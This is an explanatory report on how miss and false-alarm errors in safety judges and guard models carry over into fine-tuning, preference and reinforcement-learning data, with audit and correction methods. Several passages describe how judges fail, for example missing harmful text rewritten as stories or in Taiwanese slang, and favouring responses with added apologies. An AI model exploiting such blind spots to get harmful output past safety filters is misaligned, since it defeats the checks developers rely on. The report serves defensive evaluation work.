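# How errors in safety judges carry over into models trained on the data they filter

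## Where safety judges act in training, and the two errors they make

A safety judge is an automated system that reads a prompt, or a prompt and the response to it, and labels the text safe or harmful. Developers of language models rely on these judges because nobody can read millions of training examples by hand. A judge may be a small classifier, a general-purpose language model given a moderation prompt, or a guard model, which is a language model trained specifically for this job, such as Llama Guard, WildGuard or Qwen3Guard. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a typical design. The guard model receives a safety policy, a list of harm categories and the conversation, and it writes a verdict and the category of harm. For a response, it also labels whether the response was a refusal.

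Safety judges are best known as filters on live chatbots, where a wrong verdict affects one conversation, but developers also use them in training, where a wrong verdict influences what a second model learns. This second model is called the trained model, or the policy in papers on reinforcement learning. Developers often use the same judges for both purposes, so the same weaknesses appear in both. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, describes developers using production-style classifiers offline to clean fine-tuning data. It warns that a classifier that cannot spot some kind of content in production will also miss it in the development pipeline, and suggests using a larger, slower judge for the offline work.

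### What counts as truly harmful

Here, "truly harmful" means that careful human reviewers would label the content harmful, and a judge's verdict is wrong when it differs from their label. This standard is imperfect because reviewers disagree.

The best-known figures come from Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *BeaverTails*, a dataset of questions and answers with human safety labels. More than 70 crowdworkers checked exchanges against 14 categories of harm, and an exchange counted as safe only if it carried no risk under any of the 14. In the larger release of the dataset, 3.34 people on average labelled each exchange. They agreed on the safety label 81.68% of the time. When the task was to rank several responses by harmlessness, agreement fell to 60.91%. The questions came from collections written to provoke bad behaviour, so everyday text would probably cause less dispute. A single written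 policy may help too: Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026), in *CourtGuard*, had three annotators label attack responses against one published safety policy and report a kappa of 0.786. (Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 1 as perfect agreement, so it does not compare directly with the BeaverTails percentages.)

Some of the disagreement is about the rules rather than the text. The Qwen Team found that WildGuard's verdicts fit one public dataset well but were far too strict for another, whose labellers followed more permissive guidelines. The team's own guard model therefore has a middle label, "controversial", for text that reasonable policies would treat differently. People dispute the labels in more than a few percent of cases, so an error rate of a few percent measured against them is less reliable than it looks.

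### Misses and false alarms

Suppose a developer has 10,000 responses, and 10% of them are truly harmful. This true share of harmful items before any filtering is called the harm rate. The developer runs a judge that misses 11% of the harmful responses and flags 5% of the safe ones. These figures are illustrative, and published error rates vary a great deal between judges and test sets. This report uses the same responses and judge as its example throughout.

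| | Judge passes it as safe | Judge flags it as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Truly harmful (1,000)** | Miss: 110 | Correct flag: 890 |
| **Truly safe (9,000)** | Correct pass: 8,550 | False alarm: 450 |

A miss is harmful text that the judge passes as safe. A false alarm is safe text that it flags as harmful. The miss rate, *m*, is the share of harmful items that the judge passes, here 110 out of 1,000, or 0.11. The false-alarm rate, *f*, is the share of safe items that it flags, here 450 out of 9,000, or 0.05. Although the miss rate is higher, the judge produces about four times as many false alarms as misses because there are nine times as many safe items as harmful ones. Contamination, a third measure, is the share of the items the judge passes that are harmful.

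Two other measures describe the trained model rather than the judge. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests to which the model gives harmful help. Overrefusal is refusing harmless requests.

### "False positive" has two opposite meanings

Readers of the research papers will encounter conflicting terms. In safety papers, "positive" means that the judge found harm, just as a positive medical test means that the test found the disease. When a judge flags harmless wellness advice, Suleymanov and colleagues call that a false positive. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026), which describes a compact judge for text and images, likewise reports a false-positive rate on harmless inputs.

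In papers on reward noise, by contrast, "positive" means that the response got the reward. These papers study reinforcement learning in which an automatic checker rewards responses it judges to be good. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a theoretical analysis of noisy rewards with experiments on coding, defines false positives as incorrect solutions that receive positive reward. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty checkers, uses the term in the same sense.

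When a safety judge passes a harmful response and training rewards it, the error counts as a false negative in safety papers and a false positive in reward-noise papers. Advice to "keep false positives low" therefore means opposite things in the two literatures. To avoid this confusion, this report uses "miss" and "false alarm" throughout, even when describing papers that use the other terms. In the survey, ρ⁺ corresponds to the miss rate and ρ⁻ to the false-alarm rate.

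### Random and systematic errors

Two judges with the same error rates can make very different mistakes. Gupta and Joshi call an error random when its probability depends only on whether the response is truly good or bad, and systematic when it also depends on some other property of the text. They mention format and keywords as examples. For safety judges, topic and dialect are also obvious candidates.

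The 450 false alarms in the table could be random or systematic, and the false-alarm rate would be 5% either way. If they are random, they affect 5% each of recipes, homework help and medical questions. If they are systematic, all 450 might be answers that mention lethal doses of drugs, and the judge may make almost no errors on anything else. Unlike random errors, systematic errors depend on a property of the text, which a model can learn to produce or avoid.

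For random errors one number sums up how much information the verdict carries. Score a pass as 1 and a flag as 0. Harmful responses then average *m*, and safe responses average 1 − *f*. The gap between the two averages is Youden's J:

$$J = (1 - f) - m = 1 - m - f$$

J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses, because guessing gives safe and harmful responses the same average score. In the running example, safe responses average 0.95 and harmful ones 0.11, so J is 0.84.

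### One question, four places

A nurse on a surgical ward might ask a chatbot how much morphine would kill an adult. A straight answer would give the range at which doses become dangerous, the signs of an overdose and the treatment. A harmful answer would also explain how to give a fatal dose without anyone noticing. Careful reviewers would label the question harmless, the first answer safe and the second harmful. This borderline question is hard for a judge because a poisoner might use the same words. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes a training set of such prompts, which are harmless but built around words or topics that often go with harmful requests. Professional contexts are one of the set's 18 types of prompt.

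#### Dropping responses before supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example responses, so the simplest use of a judge is to remove bad examples before training. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the report on an NVIDIA model of that name, describes this as the last step in preparing safety data. A content-moderation classifier screens the finished responses, and the developers remove any it flags. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) reports that the developers of the Apertus models tried several classifiers on samples that volunteers had labelled, chose one based on Qwen3-32B, and used it to label the entire fine-tuning dataset.

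If the judge misses the nurse's harmful answer, the trained model receives it as an example to imitate. A false alarm on the straight answer removes an example of answering such a question. That removal alone doesn't teach the model to refuse, but refusals of similar questions may well remain in the set, because a judge of harm is unlikely to flag them.

Some developers revise flagged responses instead of dropping them, which makes a false alarm more harmful. *GR-SAP* (2026) describes a method for preserving a model's safety training during later fine-tuning, in which a guard model finds unsafe responses and the developers revise them to teach refusal. They report that keeping the revised examples gave better safety than excluding them. With this method, a false alarm would replace a harmless answer with a refusal.

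#### Labelling prompts to set the target

A judge can also act before a response exists. *Nemotron 3 Super* describes a method that chooses a type of response for each safety prompt, using the prompt's metadata, its annotated safety category and small classifiers that detect such things as self-harm risk or hidden adversarial instructions. The type may be a brief refusal, supportive resources such as a helpline, or an answer to the harmless part of the request. The method then generates a response of that type, which becomes the training target.

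If the judge raises a false alarm here on the nurse's question, the target answer becomes a refusal or a helpline number, and the model directly learns the wrong response. A miss requires a truly harmful prompt, such as the same question with an added line saying that the asker wants to harm a rich uncle. If the judge passes that prompt, the target becomes a full answer.

How a judge's error affects the trained model can depend on what the data are for. *Safety for Whom?* includes harmless prompts to teach a model not to refuse because of surface cues, and WildGuard removes any generated prompt that it classifies as genuinely harmful. A false alarm deletes a prompt that would have taught the model to answer people like the nurse. A miss leaves a harmful request in a set meant to teach compliance, unless the later check on responses removes it.

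#### Choosing the preferred response in a pair

Much of training after the first fine-tuning uses comparisons: two responses to one prompt, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, trains a model on such pairs without building a separate reward model first. For a prompt *x* with preferred response *y_w* and rejected response *y_l*, the loss is

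$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

Here π_θ is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy from before this stage, σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how closely the model must stay to the copy. Each update makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely. The update is stronger the more the model's current ranking contradicts the label. This is sensible when the label is right, but when a judge has reversed the pair, the update is strongest where the model had ranked the two responses correctly.

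*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), on a smaller NVIDIA model, shows how a judge's verdicts become preference pairs. For a safe prompt, the preferred response has passed a content-safety classifier, and the rejected response is a refusal the developers deliberately produced. For a harmful prompt, the preferred response is safe and the rejected one is harmful. The developers used these pairs to train a reward model, which scores responses in later reinforcement learning, but the same pairs could be used for DPO.

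The nurse's question is a safe prompt. If the classifier misses the harmful answer, that answer can become the preferred response in a pair where a refusal is rejected, and training then favours harmful help over refusing. Wrongly flagging the straight answer does less damage, since the developers sample responses from five models and another candidate may take its place. The damage is greater if an earlier judge has already labelled the question harmful, because the straight answer can then become the rejected response and a refusal the preferred one.

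#### Scoring responses in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses and training reinforces those that score well, and the judge's verdict can be the score. In one experiment, the Qwen Team gave a response a reward of 1 if Qwen3Guard labelled both the model's reasoning and its final answer safe, and 0 otherwise. They counted "controversial" as unsafe.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning, is a common way to learn from such scores. The model writes a group of responses to one prompt, and the algorithm compares each reward *r_i* with the rest of the group:

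$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The result, called the advantage, is positive for responses that beat their group's average and negative for those below it. The model becomes "more like the answers marked as correct and less like the others", as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts it. (The Qwen Team's experiment used a different algorithm, GSPO.)

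Each response's advantage is computed relative to its group, so one wrong verdict changes the advantage of every response in the group. Suppose the model answers the nurse four times, with two straight answers and two refusals, all of them safe. A correct judge gives all four a reward of 1, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. If the judge wrongly flags one straight answer and gives it a reward of 0, the rewards average 0.75 with a standard deviation of about 0.43. The flagged answer then gets an advantage of −1.73, and the other three responses, including both refusals, get +0.58.

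A miss, by contrast, can remove the penalty for a harmful response or even reward it. If only one of the four responses is harmful, it gets −1.73 when the judge catches it, but when the judge misses it, all four rewards are equal and training does not correct it. If all four are harmful and the judge misses just one, that response gets +1.73, and the model becomes more likely to write it again.

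## Measuring a judge's error rates

The running example assumes that *m* is 11% and *f* is 5%. A real developer starts with only the responses and the judge's verdicts, and has to estimate both rates by having people label some of the responses. Published scores for the judge are a poor substitute, because its error rates change with the text it judges, the safety policy and even the wording of its instructions.

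### Auditing a sample

The sample has to come from the data that the judge will filter. Picking responses at random is the simplest design, but it wastes labels, because harmful responses are scarce and missed ones are scarcer. Among 500 random responses from the running example, about 50 would be harmful, and the judge would have missed five or six of those. If people found five misses in 50, the true miss rate could be anywhere from 4% to 21%. (This is a 95% Wilson interval, a standard interval for proportions that holds up fairly well with small counts.)

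A better design divides the data by the judge's verdict and samples each group at its own rate. The judge in the example flags 1,340 responses and passes 8,660. Suppose people label one in five of the flagged responses and one in ten of the passed ones:

| Verdict | Labelled | Found harmful | Found safe | Scaled up to the full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 268 of 1,340 | 178 | 90 | 890 harmful, 450 safe |
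| **Passed** | 866 of 8,660 | 11 | 855 | 110 harmful, 8,550 safe |

Each labelled response in the flagged group represents five responses, and each one in the passed group represents ten. After this reweighting, *m* is 110 out of 1,000, or 11%, and *f* is 450 out of 9,000, or 5%. The raw counts give 11 out of 189 (5.8%) for *m* and 90 out of 945 (9.5%) for *f*. A developer who used them would think the judge misses about half as much harm as it does and raises nearly twice as many false alarms.

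Even with 1,134 labels, the 95% interval for the miss rate *m* runs from about 6% to 18%, because the estimate depends on just 11 harmful responses in the passed group. Halving the width of that interval would take about four times as many labels from the passed group. The interval for *f* is much narrower, from about 4.3% to 5.9%. Both intervals come from a normal approximation on the log-odds scale. A bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws the labelled responses and recalculates the rates, gives similar figures and works better for complicated designs.

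Even if none of *n* labelled items is harmful, the true share of harmful items could be as high as about 3/*n*. So if a sample of 300 passed responses contains no harmful ones, 1% of the passed group could still be harmful. That would be 87 missed responses, a miss rate of about 9%.

A sample of only the responses a judge flagged shows how many of the flags are wrong, but it cannot give that judge's miss rate. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a large audit of safety judges, used such a sample to save its labelling budget, since harm is so rare among passed responses.

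The developer should also divide the sample by topic, since errors may be systematic. If all 450 false alarms fell among 500 safe answers about drug doses, the false alarm rate would be 5% overall but 90% on that topic. The developer can label extra answers on sensitive topics without distorting the overall estimate, as long as it records the sampling rates.

Labellers should apply the developer's own written policy, without seeing the judge's verdict. Their mistakes matter most in the passed group. If they wrongly labelled 1% of the safe responses in that group harmful, the scaled-up total would include about 86 misses that the judge didn't make, and the estimate of *m* would rise from 11% to 18%. Rechecking every passed response labelled harmful takes little work and prevents most of these errors.

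People also miss real problems. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied the automated judge of a food-ordering chatbot. Two annotators independently checked 80 conversations without seeing the judge's scores, and they agreed on 72. In seven of the eight disagreements, one annotator had found a real defect that the other had missed.

### Why benchmark scores do not transfer

Developers of guard models publish accuracy or F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful items caught. Both scores depend on how much of the test set is harmful. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four safety judges on 100 responses, half of them harmful. WildGuard flagged 98% of the harmful responses and 12% of the safe ones, so about 89% of its flags were correct. With the same error rates on the running example's data, where one response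 in ten is harmful, WildGuard would make 980 correct flags and 1,080 false alarms, so fewer than half its flags would be correct.

The miss rate and false-alarm rate don't have this problem, because each is calculated within a single class. But they depend on what the harmful and safe texts look like. Eiras and colleagues had a language model rewrite the same responses in other styles, and human annotators confirmed that almost every safety label still applied. The table shows the judges' error rates on the original responses and on versions rewritten as stories.

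| Judge | Miss rate: original | Miss rate: story | False-alarm rate: original | False-alarm rate: story | J: original | J: story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| WildGuard | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.86 | 0.82 |

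The HarmBench classifier's miss rate tripled, rising by 0.24. WildGuard's miss rate rose by 0.10 while its false-alarm rate halved, so J barely changed and WildGuard had mostly become more lenient. Llama Guard shifted slightly in the opposite direction. Bullet points made little difference to any judge's miss rate. These figures are rough because they are based on only 50 harmful responses. WildGuard's original miss rate of 2% represents a single missed response, with an interval from about 0.4% to 10.5%. Still, a developer whose data include a lot of fiction should not rely on a miss rate measured on plain instructions.

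Surface features also sway judges that compare two responses, for example to label preference pairs. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, gave 11 judge models pairs in which the second response was a copy of the first with an apology added at the start. The two were equally safe, so the right answer was a tie. Most judges preferred the apologetic copy, and the skew reached 98% for GPT-4 Turbo.

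That test exaggerates the problem, because the apology was the only difference between the responses. When the researchers added apologies to one side of ordinary pairs from two different models, the winning rate moved by at most 15 points, while changing the order of the responses moved it by up to 29. One judge, Command R, favored responses without apologies in both tests, so a correction designed for one judge could make another worse.

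#### The judge's instructions

A prompted language model has no single error rate, because its verdicts depend on the prompt. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 versions of a judging prompt with the same definition of harm and used them all with one judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The judge read responses from six models to 400 harmful requests. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses that the judge called harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across the prompts, a difference of 24.2 points. Rewording alone, with the prompt's structure and the judge's assigned role held fixed, accounted for up to 20.1 points.

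Most of this instability came from one topic. Verdicts on copyright requests moved by 39.6 points between prompts, while verdicts on every other topic moved by at most 5.4. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment shows how much the prompts disagree but not which one is right. An audit's estimates of *m* and *f* therefore apply only to the model version and exact prompt tested, and they no longer apply if the developer edits the prompt.

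In *Reliable to Expressive*, Lim, Choi and Kim (2026) had human labels for 520 exchanges about financial crime and regulation. They gave each judge three sets of criteria. Llama Guard 3 missed 27% of the harmful responses under criteria modelled on HarmBench, 16% under criteria modelled on ShieldGemma and 5% under criteria written for finance.

The second result is worse than its miss rate suggests. Llama Guard's accuracy with those criteria was only 59.6%, which implies that it flagged roughly three-quarters of the safe responses and that J was below 0.1. This was a hard test for Llama Guard, because the paper promotes a rival judge and Llama Guard's developers built it around a fixed list of harms. But developers do paste their own policies into guard models, and a low miss rate could mislead them if they don't also check the false alarm rate.

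#### Whose policy the labels follow

A judge can also score lower on a benchmark because its safety policy differs from the benchmark's. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a guard model that can count "controversial" prompts as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). On Aegis, a dataset with a strict policy, the largest version scored an F1 of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's more permissive moderation dataset, the same version scored 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode.

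The disagreement is greater for prompts than for responses. The Qwen Team suggests that some datasets are designed to let borderline prompts through and rely on the chatbot to answer safely, while others are designed to block them at the start. The nurse's question about morphine could be labeled "safe" in one benchmark and "unsafe" in another. A high score on either benchmark is therefore weak evidence about the judge's errors under a hospital's policy, so the audit needs labels that follow the developer's own policy.

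### From the flag rate to the harm rate

Once a developer knows *m* and *f*, the judge's verdicts can be used to estimate how much harm a new, unlabelled batch contains. Let *h* be the harm rate and *r* the flag rate, the share of all items that the judge flags. Some flags are harmful items that the judge caught, and the rest are false alarms:

$$r = h(1 - m) + (1 - h)f = f + h(1 - m - f)$$

Solving for *h* gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

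$$h = \frac{r - f}{1 - m - f}$$

The numerator subtracts the flags the judge would raise even if everything were safe. The denominator is Youden's J. If the judge flags 14% of a new batch, and *f* is 5% and *m* is 11%, the estimated harm rate is 0.09/0.84, or 10.7%.

This estimate is sensitive to *f* because most items are safe, so a small change in *f* accounts for a large share of the flags. If the false-alarm rate were 8%, the harm rate would be 0.06/0.81, or 7.4%, and if it were 2%, the harm rate would be 0.12/0.87, or 13.8%. The miss rate matters much less. Anywhere in the audit's interval of 6% to 18%, the estimated harm rate stays between about 10% and 12%.

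The variance shows the same thing. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula that covers uncertainty in both the verdicts and the labels. Their "positive" is a correct answer, so in the terms used here, it becomes

$$\text{Var}(\hat{h}) \approx \frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{r(1-r)}{N} + h^2\,\frac{m(1-m)}{n_h} + (1-h)^2\,\frac{f(1-f)}{n_s}\right]$$

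where *N* is the number of items in the new batch, and *n_h* and *n_s* are the numbers of truly harmful and truly safe items that people have labelled. At a harm rate of 10.7%, the weight on the last term is about 70 times the weight on the middle one. With 10,000 new items and 100 labels of each kind, the 95% interval is about 4.7 points either side of the estimate. With 40 harmful and 160 safe labels, close to the split that Lee and colleagues recommend for these error rates, it shrinks to 3.9 points. That split is best for estimating the harm rate, and a developer who mainly wants to know *m* needs more harmful items.

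Lee and colleagues also compare the corrected estimate with one that ignores the judge and uses only human labels on a random sample. For the judge in the running example, their formula gives the corrected estimate a variance only about 17% lower than that of human labels alone, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge. On a benchmark of human preferences between chatbots, none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough to improve on human labels alone.

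The correction is more useful when labels from one batch must be reused for later batches. Within a single batch, a developer who has just done an audit can skip the correction and instead average the harmful rates among flagged and passed responses, weighting each by its group's share of the batch. In the running example, 13.4% of responses are flagged and 66.4% of those are harmful, while 86.6% are passed and 1.27% of those are harmful, so 10% of all responses are harmful. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that methods based on this idea give narrower intervals than Rogan–Gladen if the labelled items are a random sample of the same data.

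If the harm rate doubles to 20% in the next batch and *m* and *f* stay the same, the judge will flag 21.8% of responses. The weighted average, using the old shares of harmful items among flagged and passed responses, will give an estimate of 15.5%. This is too low because both shares rise when harm becomes more common. Rogan–Gladen gives the correct rate, (0.218 − 0.05)/0.84 = 20%. Lee and colleagues confirmed this advantage in simulations where the harm rate changed and the judge's error rates did not.

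### When the correction fails

Dividing by J magnifies every error in the numerator. For the judge in the running example, a one-point error in the flag rate changes the estimate by 1.2 points. If J were 0.05, the same error would change it by 20 points. Collecting more verdicts would not fix this, because the errors in *m* and *f* would remain.

The correction also fails when the judge flags nothing. If *r* is zero, the formula gives zero or a negative number, whatever the true harm rate. For Zhang and colleagues' food-ordering chatbot, the automated check that decided whether a conversation had failed flagged none of 100 conversations, although people confirmed 23 defects in them.

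This happened partly because the final check did not use the judge's scores and responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules. The judge's notes often described the problems anyway. In a later set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125, and the check passed all of them. A developer should therefore audit the decision that removes or rewards an example, rather than the judge's raw output.

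Correcting a judge's verdicts with error rates measured on another model's outputs can be worse than not correcting them. Fiedler (2026) tested this in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* with judges that mark exam answers as right or wrong, a task that differs from safety judging but uses the same mathematics. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind (95% interval: 19 to 49).

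The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's, so one set of error rates could not fit both. Giving each model its own error rates removed the confident mistake, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, too wide to show which model was better. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's error rates and J with intervals for each model, and making weaker claims when J is low or differs between models.

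*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that safety judges validated on one model's outputs can become unreliable on another's. Developers often collect training data from several models, so an audit of that data should measure the judge's error rates separately for each source model, as it does for each topic.

### Measuring again after training

Training changes the model's outputs, so the developer has to estimate *m* and *f* again. The judge's miss rate is likely to be higher than the old estimate, because training has favoured outputs that the judge passes. Suppose a judge catches plain instructions for causing harm but misses the same instructions in a story, and that training removes only the plain ones. The judge then misses nearly all the harmful outputs that remain, even if it missed only 11% of those in the training data, and it reports almost no harm. Real training will rarely remove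 one kind of harm so completely, but the judge that did the filtering is still poorly suited to finding the harm it missed.

A second judge avoids some of this circularity, but it needs its own audit and may share errors with the first. After using Qwen3Guard's verdicts as rewards, the Qwen Team measured safety with two other judges. For one trained model, a large Qwen model rated 86.5% of responses safe, while WildGuard rated 98.1% safe. The first figure implies about seven times as many unsafe responses as the second. Without human labels or error rates for either judge on these outputs, we can't tell which figure is closer to the truth.

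How far two judges agree depends on what they measure. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) audited 21 openly available models on four sets of prompts and had two judges, a Llama model and a Qwen model, classify every response as a refusal, safe help or unsafe help. The judges' overrefusal rates were almost perfectly correlated (*r* = 0.990), but their rates of harmful help were much less so (*r* = 0.356). For Llama 3.1 8B on one test of hateful content, the judges put overrefusal at 8.61% and 8.71%, but harmful help at 0.11% and 1.12%.

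The two judges disagreed mostly on responses that gave partial or indirect help, or that began with a warning. A refusal is usually easy to recognise, but deciding whether a hedged answer is harmful requires a threshold, and the judges used different ones. A developer can therefore trust a judge's verdicts more when checking a trained model for overrefusal than when checking it for leaked harm, although agreement between judges doesn't prove that either is right.

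The second check is even harder when harm rates are low. Suppose a new judge with an *f* of 5% and an *m* of 11% flags 5.5% of the trained model's outputs. The corrected harm rate is 0.6%. If *f* is really 4.5%, the corrected rate doubles to 1.2%, and if *f* is 5.5%, it falls to zero. When harm rates are this low, it is better to have people label all the flagged outputs, which are few enough for this to be practical, and to use the remaining labels on a sample of the outputs that both judges passed.

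## What a filter lets through and what it throws away

A developer who has estimated *m* and *f* can calculate the filter's effect on the training data. In the running example, the filter keeps 8,660 responses, of which 110 (1.27%) are harmful, and throws away 450 safe ones.

### The contamination formula

The 1.27% comes from Bayes' rule. If *h* is the harm rate, a share *hm* of all responses is harmful and gets through, and a share (1 − *h*)(1 − *f*) is safe and gets through. Dividing the first share by the sum of the two gives the contamination, *c*:

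$$c = \frac{hm}{hm + (1-h)(1-f)}$$

The same rule is easier to use as odds, meaning the number of harmful responses for each safe one:

$$\frac{c}{1-c} = \frac{h}{1-h} \times \frac{m}{1-f}$$

The filter multiplies the odds of harm by *m*/(1 − *f*), whatever the initial odds. For this judge, the multiplier is 0.11/0.95, or about 0.116. Now suppose the prompts are adversarial and half of the 10,000 responses are harmful. The judge passes 550 harmful responses and 4,750 safe ones. Contamination is therefore 10.4%, eight times the earlier figure, even though the judge's error rates are the same.

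At ordinary error rates, contamination depends mostly on the miss rate, *m*. Halving *m* in the original example would cut contamination from 1.27% to 0.64%. Quadrupling *f* to 20% would raise it only to 1.5%, but the filter would throw away 1,800 safe responses instead of 450.

Real judges differ a lot in which error they make. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested language models on the same roughly 1,400 items, about half of them harmful, from seven safety benchmarks. The table applies some of the measured error rates to the 10,000 responses in the running example.

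| Judge | *m* | *f* | Harmful responses kept | Safe responses lost | Contamination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 0.110 | 0.050 | 110 | 450 | 1.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.075 | 0.272 | 75 | 2,448 | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.249 | 0.057 | 249 | 513 | 2.9% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.541 | 0.098 | 541 | 882 | 6.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.077 | 0.848 | 77 | 7,632 | 5.3% |

Llama and Gemma miss about the same amount of harm, but the share of harmful responses in Llama's filtered set is almost five times as high because Llama lets through so few safe ones. The table is more useful for illustrating this arithmetic than for ranking the judges, since these are mostly small, older models and many of Hu's items were prompts or statements rather than responses.

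The rarer harm is, the more of the discarded material is safe: 5% of it at a harm rate of 50%, 34% in the running example and 85% at a harm rate of 1%. Web text is an extreme case. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes an audit of 975 web documents that a classifier had scored as severely harmful. The audit confirmed 2.7% of them as severe and found 61% benign. Typical false alarms included source code, domain registration records and safety data sheets, which explain how to handle dangerous chemicals. (The developers used the classifier to decide where to add written reflections, so a wrong flag didn't delete the document.)

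Some developers choose to accept this waste. *DETER* (2026), a study of how to keep a topic out of a model during pretraining, used a filter that removed 99% of medical documents, but more than half of what it removed was not medical. The threshold with the best F1 would have let through 15% of the medical documents instead of 1%.

### When the errors fall on one topic

Suppose again that 500 of the safe responses are about drug doses, and that 400 of the 450 false alarms are among them. The filter keeps only 100 of these dose responses, so their share of the safe data drops from 5.6% to 1.2%. It removes only 50 of the 8,500 safe responses on other topics.

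The remaining dose responses are also more contaminated. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 harmful responses are about doses. If the judge misses 11 of them, its usual rate, the filtered data on this topic contain 100 safe responses and 11 harmful ones, so 9.9% are harmful. If it instead misses 55 of them and 55 of the other 900, then 35% of the filtered dose responses are harmful, compared with 0.65% of the rest of the data. The overall figure is 1.27% in both cases.

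*TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) found this kind of clustering in prompts from Taiwan. In its strict mode, Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged 21 of 532 safe prompts (3.9%), and 18 of those 21 were about politics. One asked for a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine in the voice of Taiwan's president. Llama Guard 3 missed 58 of 133 harmful prompts. About 69% of its misses used a format from Taiwanese internet slang that presents a hostile or sexual remark as a casual question. A filter with this weakness would leave such remarks in the training data while removing blunter versions of them.

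Flag rates also differ between groups of people, though the differences are harder to interpret. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) studied web sentences that at least one of four pretraining filters had flagged. Llama Guard flagged 38.1% of the sentences mentioning transgender people and 21.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. For Qwen3Guard, the rates were 68.3% and 43.6%.

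A group can have a high flag rate without many false alarms, because it may come up more often in text that really is harmful. The clearest example is Central Americans. Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of the sentences that mentioned them, against 26.2% for other regions, but a list of sexual terms matched 99.3% of the same sentences, so sexual content may explain most of the gap. Still, two annotators read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 91.3% of those that the guard models flagged. The sample was chosen to include many cases where the systems disagreed, so this figure doesn't apply to web text in general, but it suggests that many of the flags were false alarms.

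### Adding a second judge

A developer could run a second judge and keep only the responses that both judges pass. If the judges' errors were independent, the share of harmful responses getting past both would be the product of the two miss rates. Two judges like the one in the running example would let through 1.2% of harmful responses (0.11 × 0.11), or 12 instead of 110. Contamination would fall to 0.15%, but the judges would throw away about 880 safe responses instead of 450.

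Judges tend to miss the same harmful responses. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) tested judges before using one of them in reinforcement learning. The test used 267 responses from WildGuardTest that human labellers had marked as harmful. Jev, a commercial judge that returns a probability, confidently passed 30 of them as safe. At a matching confidence level, Llama Guard 3 passed 29 and WildGuard passed 33. If their errors were independent, Jev and Llama Guard 3 would share about three misses, but they shared 15. Jev and WildGuard shared 16.

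So about 6% of the harmful responses got past both judges, rather than about 1%. In the running example, that leaves about 60 harmful responses and a contamination of about 0.7%. The second judge still helps, but it removes a little under half of the contamination, while multiplying the miss rates would predict a reduction of almost 90%. Some of the shared misses may also be responses whose harmful label is disputable. When two annotators in the same study checked a different set of responses, they disagreed most on those that Jev passed and another judge flagged.

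Errors overlap outside safety too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models decide whether one sentence followed from another, on 1,000 items that 100 people each had labelled. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. Kohli converts the average correlation between the judges' errors, φ, into a number of effectively independent votes:

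$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\varphi}$$

With *k* = 9 judges and φ = 0.39, the panel is equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise this above 1/φ, or about 2.6. The counts for Jev and Llama Guard imply a correlation of about 0.45 between their misses, so safety judges may be no more independent than the models in Kohli's panel.

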